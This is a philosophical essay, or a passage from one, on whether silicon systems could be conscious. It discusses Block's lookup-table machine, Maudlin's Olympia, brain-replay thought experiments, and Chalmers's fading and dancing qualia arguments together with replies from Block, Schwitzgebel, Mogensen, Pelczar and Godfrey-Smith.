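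The Toggle's lamp is on after an odd number of pulses. If it receives a pulse, nothing, a pulse and a pulse over four seconds, its lamp is on, on, off, on. A tape that always switches a lamp on, on, off, on will match the Toggle for this history but for none of the other 15 possible four-second histories. A table with the right lamp setting for every history of up to four seconds will match it for all 16, but needs 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 entries. For histories of up to a minute, the table needs about 2.3 billion billion entries, while the Toggle still needs only one switch.

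### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a lookup table that can hold a conversation. Programmers first list every possible hour-long typed exchange between a judge and the machine in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine picks at random an exchange that begins with A and types that exchange's second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine picks an exchange that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

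Block takes an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour-long conversation of 100 sentences could then be any of (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, strings. In his smaller version, the programmers choose just one reply to anything the judge might type, so only the judge's 50 sentences can vary, leaving 10^750 conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, too few to store either set. Block says the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, namely that it is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

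Block's machine has this capacity, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Similarly, a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other will seem brilliant without knowing much about chess. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. That is harder to maintain if the programmers work out exactly what a real person would say, since the machine's behaviour would then be the same as hers for the hour.

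Block extends the idea to a robot that behaves like a person in every situation. Senses can have limited resolution without any loss of intelligence, so he imagines Martians whose eyes deliver pictures in black and white dots. A picture with a million dots has 2^1,000,000, or about 10^301,030, possible versions. The number of picture sequences in any given period is therefore finite, and programmers could in principle list a response to each. The table would eventually run out, but Block points out that no human could pass a 500-year test either.

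So a device can have all of a person's behavioural dispositions for a lifetime and work nothing like a brain. We can exclude it by requiring its internal parts to correspond to the brain's, as Chalmers does, because a single table has nothing that corresponds to individual neurons. (Pelczar, who thinks only a brain's inputs and outputs matter, would accept the table as a mind.) But suppose each chip in a silicon brain contained a table of the corresponding neuron's responses to every possible history. The chips would affect one another just as the neurons did. Since Chalmers leaves open what the components are made of, it seems he would have to accept this brain as a duplicate.

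### Maudlin's Olympia

A lookup table responds correctly to other inputs but has the wrong internal states. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, describes a machine that goes through the right states while doing almost nothing. He starts with Klara, a machine running a program that supposedly produces an experience, such as a toothache. Klara stores information in water troughs, each of which is full or empty, and reads and changes them as the program requires. He then builds a second machine, Olympia, in four steps:

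1. He puts the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them during one particular run. If she returns to a trough, he adds a second trough at the later point and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always have the same contents.
2. He replaces Klara with an arm that moves from left to right, filling and emptying the troughs as she would have done in that run. The arm does the same thing whatever the troughs contain.
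3. He fixes a float at each trough at the water level that the run requires. A latch releases the float as the arm arrives, so the float moves only if the level is different.
4. He connects each float by a chain to a spare copy of Klara, which a wooden block holds in the state she would have reached at that step. If a float moves, it pulls out the block, the copy takes over and the arm stops.

We could do the same with the lamp tape. We add a sensor that compares each pulse with the recorded history, and four spare Toggles set to off, on, on and off. If the pulse due in the third second doesn't arrive, the third spare takes over, already in the right position. A fifth spare, set to on, can take over after the tape ends. The device now matches the Toggle on all 16 histories, but the spares do nothing if the original history is repeated.

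Olympia likewise responds correctly to every starting pattern in the troughs. When she receives the original pattern, only the arm and the latches move, while the copies of Klara stand still. Maudlin argues that three claims can't all be true:

- Running the right program on the right input is enough to produce the experience.
- Nothing can have an experience unless it carries out a non-trivial computation.
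- The experience at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time.

The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache. The third implies that the motionless copies contribute nothing to it, so the arm would have the toothache without them. But without the copies, the arm makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain, which is as trivial as a computation can be. Maudlin keeps the third claim and rejects computational theories of consciousness. Olympia therefore challenges the thesis Chalmers defends, that the right kind of computational structure is enough for a mind.

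One might reply that the activity isn't the same with and without the copies, because different things would happen under other conditions. Maudlin compares this to a pinball machine. If we remove pins that the ball never touches, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, though it would have behaved differently if we had launched it towards the gap. He also imagines hanging a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy of Klara, without touching them, so that the gears would jam if a float ever pulled out a block. Olympia would then no longer be running the program, so on a computational theory her toothache would have to stop because of pieces of metal that touch nothing. In another version, the chains slowly rust. On the same theory, the toothache would vanish when they became too weak to pull out the blocks, though nothing else would change at that moment.

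Maudlin's example of a brain is closer to the case of a silicon chip. Suppose researchers record every spike in a brain during two periods and find exactly the same pattern in both, although someone cut a synapse between the two periods that played no part in the activity. Maudlin thinks it is obvious that we should infer the person had the same experience both times. If he is right, a chip that would respond wrongly to an input it never receives doesn't change the patient's experience either.

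Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, replies that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness remains possible. This distinction doesn't obviously remove the difficulty. If an actual computation consists only of the steps a machine takes, we need to know why the arm alone doesn't perform it. If it also includes the steps the machine would have taken, the motionless copies again help determine whether the computation occurs.

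### Replaying a brain

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, replace Maudlin's troughs with real neurons. They start from the hypothesis that the firing of neurons causes consciousness. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every spike in every neuron of her brain. Electrodes then replay the recording by forcing each neuron's voltage to follow it, overriding all other influences. Her finger presses the button again because the neurons that control it fire as before. The question is whether she also sees green during the replay.

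If we say yes, Gidon and colleagues add two more steps. First, they use light to block all the synapses in her brain. The neurons can no longer affect one another, but the replay had already overridden these effects, so every neuron fires exactly as it did. Next, they cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive and play the recording into both it and the rest of her brain. They can keep cutting until the neurons are scattered far apart. Someone who thinks the firing alone produces the experience seems forced to say that the scattered neurons still produce the experience of seeing green.

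If we say no at the first step, the same spikes in the same neurons produced an experience the first time but not the second. Gidon and colleagues regard this as a serious challenge to common assumptions in neuroscience. But the two occasions clearly differ, because one neuron's spike caused another's during the recording, whereas the equipment causes both during the replay. Gidon and colleagues themselves contrast their experiment with Pylyshyn's, which changes the brain's material but keeps the causes and effects. Their own experiment removes the causes and effects, though it keeps the material in at least the first two steps.

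Gidon, Aru and Larkum's follow-up, *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), makes it harder to appeal to this difference. They simulated a network of five neurons with two input nodes. A green light activates both nodes and makes all five neurons fire, while a red or blue light activates only one node and makes one neuron fire. They recorded the response to green, then replayed it using an amplifier that compares each neuron's voltage with the recording and injects just enough current to remove any difference. When they showed the network a red light, the amplifier supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired.

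When they showed the network a green light, the neurons' activity already matched the recording, so the amplifier injected no current. The neurons caused one another's spikes in the usual way. But the network could no longer respond differently to other lights, because the amplifier would have corrected any departure from the recording. Gidon and colleagues conclude that a computation can change without any change in neural activity.

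Such a case would hardly ever occur in a real brain. If Nolte and colleagues' simulations are a good guide, random events at the synapses would soon make the brain's activity depart from the recording, even with the same stimulus, and the amplifier would have to correct it. The case therefore requires either a brain without noise or an extraordinary coincidence. But it is possible in principle, and it is simpler than Olympia.

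### Matching systems and matching histories

Functionalists can say more precisely why a recording doesn't qualify. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, defines isomorphism much as Chalmers does, by pairing the parts and states of two systems that follow the same rules. A system's history is the complete record of what its parts ("boxes") and the connections between them ("channels") did during its lifetime. Two isomorphic systems have isomorphic histories if the same pairing also matches one record to the other.

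Pruss sets out, and later attacks, a functionalist view on which a system isomorphic to a mind is itself a mind. If its history is also isomorphic to that of a mind that thinks consciously, it thinks consciously too. A silicon duplicate that grew up in another country would meet the first condition but not the second. A recording fails the first condition because it doesn't follow the rules that the brain follows. It therefore fails the second as well, even if its sequence of states seems to match the brain's, because Pruss defines isomorphic histories only for systems that are already isomorphic.

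This definition excludes recordings without excluding every imperfect chip, because we still have to choose which channels to include. If our description of a neuron includes a channel for the anaesthetic propofol, a chip that ignores propofol follows different rules, so the systems are not isomorphic. If we leave that channel out, they may be. Pruss's distinction shows that we are comparing two things, but it doesn't determine how detailed the comparison of the systems should be.

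### Do unused dispositions matter?

A patient's neurons could be replaced with chips that match them except that they don't respond to propofol. If she never receives propofol, is her experience the same as it would have been with neurons?

If experience depends only on what happens in the brain, advocates of silicon can ignore how a silicon brain would respond to fevers, drugs and injuries that never occur. But a replay of recorded brain activity can also contain everything that happens, at least if we count only the activity of each neuron. An advocate who accepts that the replay is conscious has given up the idea that organization matters, and must allow that scattered neurons may be conscious too.

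If experience also depends on what the brain would do, recordings are rightly excluded. Chalmers takes this view when he says that only a system that would make the right transitions from states that never occur counts as a real implementation. But then what the patient feels today may depend on how the chips would respond to propofol, though there is none in her body, or even to a drug that nobody will invent for a century.

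A good reason to care about dispositions is that, in the five-neuron network, the firing of all five neurons indicates a green light only because other lights have different effects. If the neurons would fire whatever the light's colour, their firing carries no information about it. Maudlin accepts that intelligence and understanding look more like dispositions than a toothache does, since a toothache happens entirely at a particular time. But he finds it odd that Olympia could solve a problem in exactly the same way on two runs, intelligently on the first and stupidly on the second, because someone had moved the pieces of metal a few centimetres.

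Mark Bishop pressed this objection against Chalmers in his 2002 paper "Counterfactuals Cannot Count". Suppose a robot has experiences because it runs the right program, and we know which inputs it will receive over the next few minutes. We remove, one by one, the transitions between states that it won't use. If it receives a pulse or nothing at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible paths, and we can remove all but one. The robot then works like a recording, so by Chalmers's standard it no longer implements the program. But every version of the robot goes through the same states and behaves in the same way. If the first has an experience and the last doesn't, then removing transitions the robot never used must have made the experience fade or vanish.

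Bishop thus turns Chalmers's own style of argument against him, but the parallel is imperfect. In Chalmers's gradual scenario, the organization stays the same throughout, so it would be strange for experience to fade while the person sincerely reported no change. Bishop's robot loses its organization. By the end, it would report a bright red experience whatever had happened to it, so its report is no better evidence of experience than a tape of someone describing red. Chalmers can therefore accept that the experience disappears, but it is harder for him to say when, because a robot that has lost one of its 1,024 paths is almost as responsive as before.

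### Which dispositions could count

A natural compromise is that only some dispositions matter. We would like a rule for choosing them that excludes recordings without making a patient's experience depend on how she would respond to drugs she never takes, and that has some justification besides giving these results.

Gidon and colleagues call a computation core if changing what it does affects experience, and auxiliary if it doesn't. In a car, the motor that drives the wheels is core to movement, while the one that opens the windows is auxiliary. Gidon and colleagues add that functionalist theories imply this distinction without drawing it formally. The definition is fine, but we can't use it to tell whether the response to propofol is core unless we already know whether changing that response affects experience.

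We could instead count only dispositions to respond to inputs that are likely to occur. A recording fails this test because it responds wrongly to almost any change in input, while a chip that ignores an unknown drug passes. But we would need a reason to set the threshold at one chance in a thousand rather than one in a million. Likelihood also depends on the patient's surroundings. If her doctor schedules an operation, propofol becomes a likely input, but it is hard to believe that the scheduling changes what she feels before anyone tells her about it.

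Pruss raises a similar problem about where to draw the line. He imagines two identical minds running in step, with a crowd of people each watching one pair of matching parts, ready to blow everything up if the two parts ever differ, which they never do. He asks whether the watchers could create an extra mind made of both systems and, if so, whether it would disappear when one watcher fell asleep. If it wouldn't, he sees no non-arbitrary answer to how many must stay awake. He also doesn't think the extra mind could exist to a degree, because its history is isomorphic to that of a full mind. But someone who thinks the watchers are essential could reply that once one falls asleep, the combined system is no longer isomorphic to a full mind, so by Pruss's own definition its history isn't either. This reply allows the extra mind to exist to a degree, but that is no easier to believe when everything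 that happens in the two systems stays the same.

Maudlin suggests a better approach. He allows that having the right program may be necessary for a mind, but adds that what a system would do must then rest directly on its physical activity. On this view, the parts of a brain must actually drive one another in the right way, and spare machinery that never moves doesn't count. The main cases then come out as follows:

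| Case | Right internal states | Parts drive one another as in the original | Right response to other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table for a whole brain | No | No | Yes, up to its time limit |
| Olympia | Yes, as Maudlin labels them | No | Yes |
| Replay that overrides the neurons | Yes | No | No |
| Replay that injects no current | Yes | Yes | No |

If we go by the third column, only the last of these cases has the original experience, which seems right. The amplifier is like a second assassin who would have fired if the first had missed. The first assassin still caused the death. Similarly, one neuron can cause another to spike even if the amplifier would have made it spike otherwise. So the view excludes ordinary recordings because they lack the right causes, without making experience depend on an amplifier that does nothing.

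It is less helpful with a chip. Propofol acts on receptors for the transmitter GABA, which are active in the patient's brain all the time, but it binds to a different site on them than GABA does. The response to propofol therefore depends on an active part if the relevant part is the whole receptor, but on an idle one if it is the binding site. The response to fever is a harder case, because it comes from the same ion channels that produce her spikes now, and we can't treat those channels as idle just because her temperature never rises.

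A defender could say that only what the channels are doing now matters, not everything they would do in other conditions. She would then have to say which features of their present activity a chip must share. If the chip only has to make the next cell spike when the neuron would have, its failure to respond to a fever that never occurs doesn't matter. But if it has to produce the spike by moving ions, it fails even at normal temperature.

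## Whether the case for silicon consciousness needs strict or loose identity

Chalmers asks what a patient would believe about her own experience while surgeons replaced her neurons with silicon chips. He argues that if silicon couldn't support experience, she would end up with absurdly false beliefs. He doesn't try to identify which features of a neuron's activity produce experience. How closely the chips must match the neurons depends on which steps of his argument rely on the match.

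Chalmers aimed to break a deadlock. Some philosophers thought that a system with the brain's organization but the wrong materials might have no qualia, the felt qualities of experience (absent qualia). Others thought it might have different experiences, such as seeing blue where we see red (inverted qualia). They gave examples like the population of China organized to work like a brain, which hardly anyone expects to be conscious. But a mass of neurons doesn't look like a promising candidate either, so our intuitions about strange systems don't settle much. Chalmers grants that absent and inverted qualia are conceivable. He argues only that they are implausible under the actual laws of nature, and he doesn't claim to have a proof.

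### The fading argument

Dave is watching a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms, a roaring crowd and a throbbing headache. The argument against absent qualia then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon system with Dave's functional organization, has no experience.
2. A series of systems leads from Dave to Robot. Each has one more chip than the last, and all of them have Dave's functional organization.
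3. Along the series, experience either disappears all at once or fades.
4. It doesn't disappear all at once.
5. So somewhere in the middle is Joe, who is conscious but whose experience has faded.
6. Since Joe has Dave's functional organization, he is as rational as Dave and makes the same judgments about his experience.
7. So Joe is rational and conscious, but wrong about almost everything he experiences.
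8. Rational, conscious beings whose minds are working properly don't go that wrong.
9. So the supposition is false, and Robot is conscious.

If step 4 were false, swapping one neuron for a chip and back again could make a whole field of experience disappear and return. Chalmers thinks this would require a kind of jump found nowhere else in the fundamental laws of nature.

Joe perhaps sees a tepid pink where Dave sees bright red, and he hears only a distant rumble. Yet he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and may even complain about the noise. Chalmers contrasts Joe with someone falling asleep, whose experience fades along with her ability to function. He also contrasts Joe with blind patients who deny their blindness because something has damaged the way they form beliefs.

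Searle suggests that the patient might realize to his horror that he is going blind, while hearing his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that there is "simply no room" for this horror. Joe's remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done in Dave, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips feel horror.

The argument relies on sameness of function at step 2, where every system has Dave's organization, and again at step 6, where Joe makes the same judgments as Dave. If we require strict functional identity, both steps are secure, because Joe matches Dave in everything he does. But the conclusion then applies only to strict duplicates, and probably no silicon system is one. Chalmers requires an exact match only at a level of detail fine enough to determine behaviour.

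With loose identity, the surgeons have to compare each system with Dave, not just with the previous system in the series, because differences within the tolerance can add up. Step 6 also changes, since Joe's judgments now only approximate Dave's. The argument still counts against large losses, however. If Joe answers 20 ms late and sometimes chooses a different word, but still describes the uniforms as bright red when he sees faded pink, he is badly wrong about his experience.

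The argument doesn't count against small differences in experience. If Joe's red is very slightly duller than Dave's, Joe might unsurprisingly fail to notice, or he might correctly mention it. The loose version therefore supports the weaker conclusion that a system whose judgments stay close to Dave's has not lost most of his experience.

The argument also works with a narrower class of inputs. Joe is still wrong about the uniforms even if he wouldn't respond to an anaesthetic. But the class must include more than the inputs of a single afternoon, because otherwise a recording would count as a functional duplicate, and a recording isn't a rational being with mistaken beliefs. Joe has to be able to answer unexpected questions, tell similar shades apart and correct himself when he misspeaks. We can therefore choose the inputs by asking what it takes to be a competent judge of one's own experience,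 without first checking what silicon can do.

### The dancing argument

The fading argument doesn't rule out inverted qualia. A system halfway between seeing red and seeing blue could have vivid experiences and be right about the differences among them. Chalmers therefore gives a separate argument, using the switch between a neural circuit and its silicon backup:

1. Suppose that a person sees red where her silicon isomorph sees blue.
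2. If surgeons replaced her brain in ten equal stages, at least one stage would change her experience by a noticeable amount.
3. They install the silicon circuit for that stage as a backup, with a switch. Her functional organization is the same whichever circuit is connected.
4. So flipping the switch changes her experience by a noticeable amount.
5. Since her organization is the same, she makes no judgment that she wouldn't have made without the flip.
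6. So her experience changes noticeably while she is paying full attention, and she doesn't notice.
7. A rational, attentive person would notice.
8. So the supposition is false.

Chalmers adds that if such changes could go unnoticed, they might be happening to all of us. The molecules in our neurons constantly move and change while the neurons keep doing the same job. We dismiss the idea that the colours we experience are switching because we assume we would notice, and someone who accepts dancing qualia has given up that assumption.

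Step 3, about the switch, and step 5, about her judgments, both involve sameness of function. With strict identity, step 5 follows immediately. With loose identity, we can't say that her brain carries on exactly as it would have without the flip. But if Nolte and colleagues' simulations are accurate, random events soon make two runs from the same state diverge, so no brain would pass that test. A fairer requirement is that the flip doesn't make her more likely to judge that something has changed.

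Suppose the subject presses a button whenever a colour seems to change. In intervals when nobody touches the switch, she presses it 2 percent of the time. If the rate is still 2 percent just after someone flips the switch, the argument works much as before. If it rises to 30 percent, she is noticing something, and we can no longer accuse her of an absurd mistake. Chalmers thinks there is no point in running the experiment, because we already know that the subject will report a constant red. We do know this if the match is exact, but if it is loose, we would have to run the experiment to find out.

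Even the strict version of the argument only limits how much the experiences of two isomorphs can differ, without showing that they are identical. As Pelczar points out, Chalmers acknowledges that a very subtle change might escape notice. If the smallest change the patient would notice is one unit, and each of the ten stages changes her experience by less than that, the total change is less than ten units. Red and blue are surely further apart than that, so she can't have gone from one to the other, but she could have gone from one red to a visibly different red. With a hundred smaller stages, the limit would be a hundred units.

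According to Mogensen, Chalmers once thought that a modified dancing argument was also the better argument against absent qualia, but now regards the fading argument as stronger.

### When function changes along with the parts

Godfrey-Smith rejects the steps that rely on sameness of function. He argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that nobody could switch seamlessly between a living controller and an artificial one, because thought and behaviour would change suddenly at some level of detail. In the gradual scenario, the patient's internal workings and behaviour would both change, "first a little, then a lot", as he puts it in his 2023 talk. We would therefore have no reason to assume that her experience stayed the same.

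He thinks that the differences inside the patient would change both her experience and her behaviour. He doesn't mean that experience depends on behaviour.

He explains why fine details could matter to experience by pointing to the brain's large-scale electrical rhythms, which don't come from spikes alone. One of his examples is an experiment by Grabowska and colleagues on fruit flies. The flies saw a large object and a small one flickering at different rates, and normally attended to the large one. The experimenters then activated a reward circuit to make the small object more attractive. The flies attended to it more often, and a faster rhythm in their brains synchronized with its flicker.

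This is evidence that the rhythms are related to attention. It doesn't establish that they produce attention, let alone experience, and Godfrey-Smith presents the link to experience as a conjecture. But if he is right, a chip that copied only a neuron's spikes would leave out something important.

Chalmers's principle avoids this objection because it covers only exact matches, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether a real silicon brain would be conscious. A more useful reply is that the size of the differences matters. If Joe's behaviour differs from Dave's only by milliseconds while his experience has faded to pink, he is still making the absurd mistake that Chalmers describes. To answer the loose version of the argument, Godfrey-Smith must either show that the differences are large enough to change what Joe believes about his experience or accept that Joe makes this mistake.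 He can't just assume that small differences will add up to a large enough one, since some networks correct errors as fast as new ones arrive.

He thinks the differences would be large. He accepts that a robot could really perceive and learn, in a coarse sense. But he doubts that a device made from standard computer materials would come close enough to a human's functional profile for us to infer that it had similar experiences. For example, neurons change through their own activity, whereas engineers design computers not to change merely because they are running.

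This part of his case depends on facts about hardware, and better hardware could weaken it. In the talk, he says his criticism frees us from having to accept that materials don't matter, but doesn't show that biological details do.

### Whether small differences stay small

Someone who thinks loose identity is enough might say that if a silicon brain works only slightly differently from a biological one, its experience should differ only slightly too. Godfrey-Smith's own remark that an extra millisecond would change experience only very slightly lends this some support.

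Chalmers's remarks about the laws of nature also give some support. He points out that even when one quantity depends sensitively on another, as in chaotic systems, there are always intermediate cases. If experience depends on physical processes in the same way, a small enough change in the brain will make only a small change in experience. This seems to fit ordinary life, since our neurons change all the time and our experience stays fairly steady.

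But continuity only rules out jumps. It still allows experience to change steeply, and it allows small changes to add up. Suppose each chip changes Dave's experience by one ten-billionth of the difference between full consciousness and none. No single chip would matter, but replacing all 86 billion neurons would produce more than eight times the change needed to remove all of his experience, if every chip reduced it.

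Suppose we could measure differences in both function and experience. If each replacement makes a functional difference of size δ, and this changes experience by at most *K*δ, then *n* replacements could change experience by as much as *nK*δ. The total stays small only if *K* is very small, if the changes mostly cancel out, or if the finished brain, compared directly with the original, still differs only slightly in function. Even then, we would need to know *K*.

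The fading argument is meant to rule out a large loss of experience. If Joe's judgments are nearly the same as Dave's, such a loss would make Joe badly mistaken. This assumes that Joe would recognize a slow change. People with cataracts often don't realize how dull and yellow their vision has become until a surgeon replaces the lens in one eye and they can compare the two, so remembering how colours used to look presumably didn't help them notice.

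Slow changes in vision usually show up in tests, however. As the lens yellows, people get worse at telling some blues apart, which an optometrist can measure. Joe, by contrast, can distinguish shades almost as well as Dave. So surgeons checking for a loose match would do better to compare the patient's performance with records from before the first operation than to ask her whether anything had changed.

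That leaves changes in experience that affect neither her judgments nor her performance. We can't infer from continuity how large these could be. Our evidence that small physical changes have small effects on experience comes from people's reports, and by hypothesis her reports would be the same whether the change was large or small. To rule out a large hidden change, we have to assume that a rational person couldn't be so wrong about her own mind. The strict version relies on this assumption too.

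### Doubts about an exact match

Ned Block attacks that assumption, so he can grant the match. In his reply to Michael Tye, he objected that inferring unchanged experience from unchanged behaviour begs the question, because the dispute is about whether experience could change while behaviour stays the same. Godfrey-Smith more or less agrees, but thinks his own point about degrees of similarity is more basic. He says that if we admit a system works in exactly the same way after its parts are replaced, this puts a lot of pressure on biological views.

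Chalmers could answer that he relies on the claim that a rational being with nothing wrong with it wouldn't be so mistaken about its own experience, not on a direct inference from behaviour to experience. But Mogensen reports that Block challenged this claim too in 2023. On a natural understanding, something is very wrong with Joe, because the processes he uses to examine his own experience are giving completely false results. Chalmers says Joe is working properly because he is functionally isomorphic to Dave. Block replies that this assumes only a functional difference could count as a fault.

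Block seems right about this. An aircraft's altimeter works out height from air pressure, so a change in the weather makes the reading wrong even though the mechanism works exactly as before. Joe's introspection could similarly run just as Dave's does and still be wrong, if introspection were reliable only in a brain made of neurons. But while we already know that altimeters depend on the weather, we would need a reason to think that the reliability of introspection depends on what the brain is made of. Mogensen agrees that the assumption about introspection needs a firmer basis, but finds Joe's situation so bizarre that he wouldn't be surprised if someone provided one.

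Pober and Schwitzgebel also think it reasonable to doubt what a patient reports partway through the replacement, and they cite earlier work by Schwitzgebel, including a paper with David Udell. Schwitzgebel objects that Chalmers needs the argument only because the people it is meant to persuade don't trust Robot when he says that he is conscious. If Joe's reports should count for more than Robot's, something must make Joe more trustworthy. But Joe and Robot have the same organization, so it is hard to see what that would be.

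One possible difference is that Joe has some experience to report, while Robot, by supposition, has none. Chalmers says something like this when he allows that Robot's claims could be wildly wrong, because in a sense nobody is there to be wrong. But Joe would use the same words even if he had no experience, so his experience doesn't seem to do much to keep his words accurate. Chalmers can still insist that a conscious being so wrong about its own experience would be unlike any we know. All the conscious beings we know have biological brains, however, and a sceptic about silicon will say that this is why their introspection works.

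The dancing argument faces a similar problem. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) considers a case in which the signals reaching the front of the brain stay exactly the same when the switch flips. If introspection depends on those signals, it isn't absurd to suppose introspection would miss a real change in experience. The signals stay the same because the match is exact, so a stricter match makes a failure to notice easier to explain. A commenter who sides with Chalmers replies, correctly, that Chalmers never claimed dancing qualia would be a contradiction, but Schwitzgebel's point is that they might not even be very surprising.

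### Mogensen's reply from vagueness

Mogensen accepts the exact match and mostly doesn't question introspection, but he denies that experience must either fade or suddenly disappear. Suppose Dave's experience simply is a certain large-scale pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern continues, but it becomes less clear that it is still *brain* activity, because there is no exact number of neurons at which a mixture of cells and silicon stops being a brain.

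On this view, Joe never sees faded pink. It is indeterminate whether he has Dave's full, vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. As the surgeons add chips, the statement that the patient has Dave's experience gradually goes from true to false. We can't truly say of any one chip that it removed the experience. Since Joe never has a faded experience, he is never mistaken about one.

Mogensen also considers people who think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. They would have to say that one chip does end the experience. To make this less strange, he imagines repeatedly writing a sentence that describes someone's socks as bright yellow, pressing the pencil more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but it still describes the socks as bright yellow until there is nothing left to read. Perhaps the physical basis of Joe's experience could likewise weaken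 while the scene he experiences remains vivid.

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that there can be borderline cases of consciousness. Mogensen replies that life evolved gradually from single cells, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious creatures seems incredible.

Mogensen has more trouble if the surgeons first replace all the neurons that handle vision. It then seems that Joe should still hear the crowd but see nothing, while insisting that he can see, so he would be badly mistaken after all. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that the neurons for hearing produce experience only as part of a pattern that spans the brain. If it is unclear whether the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, it is also unclear whether Joe hears anything.

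He calls this assumption neural holism, and admits he goes back and forth about whether to believe it. Some neuroscientists think activity in the back of the brain can produce visual experience by itself. That would undermine Mogensen's reply but help Schwitzgebel's, because such activity might never reach the areas at the front of the brain that we use to judge our own experience.

Mogensen concludes that we should be less confident that consciousness can exist in very different materials, but he doesn't rule it out. His reply depends on whether something counts as a brain, so it would work equally well whether the chips matched the neurons perfectly or only approximately.

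### Pelczar and the edges of the brain

On Pelczar's view, which he calls perimetric functionalism, only a brain's inputs and outputs matter, so the chips wouldn't have to match the brain's inner parts. He applies this view to beliefs and, under the laws of nature, to experiences. He thinks similar inputs and outputs are enough for a correspondingly similar mind, so his view doesn't require an exact match.

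Pelczar adapts the dancing argument by imagining someone called Blocky, whose brain is physically just like yours except that an enormous automated Excel workbook does the job of his visual cortex. The workbook looks up the right response to every signal that could arrive. Flipping a switch swaps your visual cortex with Blocky's workbook.

The flip doesn't change the inputs and outputs of Blocky's brain, so on Pelczar's view it doesn't change his beliefs either, and Blocky doesn't come to believe that his visual experience has changed. Pelczar thinks that a sane, sober person couldn't be wrong about a sudden, dramatic change in his own visual experience, so Blocky's must have stayed the same. But after the flip, his brain is physically just like yours was. He must therefore have had the same visual experience as you all along, except perhaps for very subtle differences.

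Pelczar says he improves on Chalmers, whose main support for the claim that beliefs stay the same is a remark that there is no room for new ones. Pelczar gives separate arguments that beliefs depend only on inputs and outputs. An obvious objection is that a belief could change without affecting either. In reply, he imagines a part deep in your brain that is always in one state when you believe something and in another when you disbelieve it. Surgeons change its state, but also rewire its connections so that the change affects nothing else. Pelczar argues that your belief stays the same. He compares the part to a wooden rod that we twist to spin a magnet. Twisting the rod normally produces an electric field, but not if the rod has come loose from the magnet.

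Pelczar has an explanation for why you might still feel that your belief had changed. Introspection might rely on the part deep in your brain because it is easy to reach, just as a dashboard gauge relies on a thermometer attached to the engine and gives a wrong reading if the thermometer comes loose.

This explanation may undermine his own argument, because if introspection can be wrong about beliefs by relying on a convenient signal, it could be wrong about experience for the same reason. Blocky's workbook sends the rest of his brain the same signals a visual cortex would, so he might judge by introspection that his vision was normal, whatever he was experiencing. Pelczar answers that introspection may be fallible, but not enough to miss a dramatic change, which is the same assumption that Block and Schwitzgebel question.

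Blocky is also very different from a creature with nothing in its head but a workbook. Most of Blocky's brain is still neurons, and we can easily suppose that they produce his beliefs. When the workbook replaces the whole brain, we can say that the creature has beliefs about its experience only if we already accept that a lookup table can have beliefs. Someone who agrees with Block that such a table has no intelligence will not accept that.

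Pelczar's view saves little work for an engineer who replaces the brain one part at a time, because each new part has to exchange the right signals with the living tissue around it. Even Blocky's workbook must match the visual cortex at every point where it connects to the rest of his brain.

### Consciousness without duplication

The disputes so far concern whether a silicon system could have the same experiences as a human being. Someone who gives up on duplicating a human brain can still ask whether other materials could support some kind of consciousness.

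Brunet and Halina (2020) take up Godfrey-Smith's idea that fine-grained functions matter, and look for machines that have them. Godfrey-Smith emphasizes that metabolism happens at the scale of nanometres, in water, and amid constant random motion. Water molecules strike each larger molecule in a cell trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this motion in useful directions. *Minds, machines, and molecules* identifies molecular devices, such as Brownian computers, that are similar in scale, surroundings and randomness, and proposes that they could be the basis of an artificial intelligence that might be sentient.

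If this is right, the features Godfrey-Smith stresses don't belong only to living things. But a device can have these three features without maintaining itself, controlling its boundaries or changing through its own activity as a cell does, and he thinks those abilities matter too. He still might not object much to the proposal, because he says an artificial system might not have to be alive to be conscious, though it would need hardware closer to ours than present-day computers have. The proposal doesn't support the case for consciousness in ordinary silicon chips, which don't work by harnessing the random motion of molecules in water.

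Pober and Schwitzgebel allow that humanlike consciousness might need something very like human neurons, but argue that other kinds of consciousness might not.

Their argument starts with extraterrestrial life. They call a species behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex cooperation, communication and pursuit of goals. The observable universe contains around a trillion galaxies. Even if only one galaxy in a billion produces a technological civilization, there will be about a thousand such species over the lifetime of the universe. This estimate is very cautious, since scientists' median estimate in one survey was more than one civilization per galaxy.

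These species probably don't all have the same chemistry. For example, silicon forms a much wider range of stable compounds in clouds of sulfuric acid, like those on Venus, than it does in water, while most other elements form fewer. Life there might use silicon alongside carbon, but the chemists Pober and Schwitzgebel cite think silicon almost certainly couldn't replace carbon as life's main building material.

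The last step is what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican Principle of Consciousness. We shouldn't assume that we are special among behaviourally sophisticated species in being conscious, just as we shouldn't assume that the Earth has a special place in the universe. If only 2 percent of these species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. Pober and Schwitzgebel suppose that at least 20 percent are conscious, which makes 200 species, and they think it unlikely that all 200 would share our chemistry.

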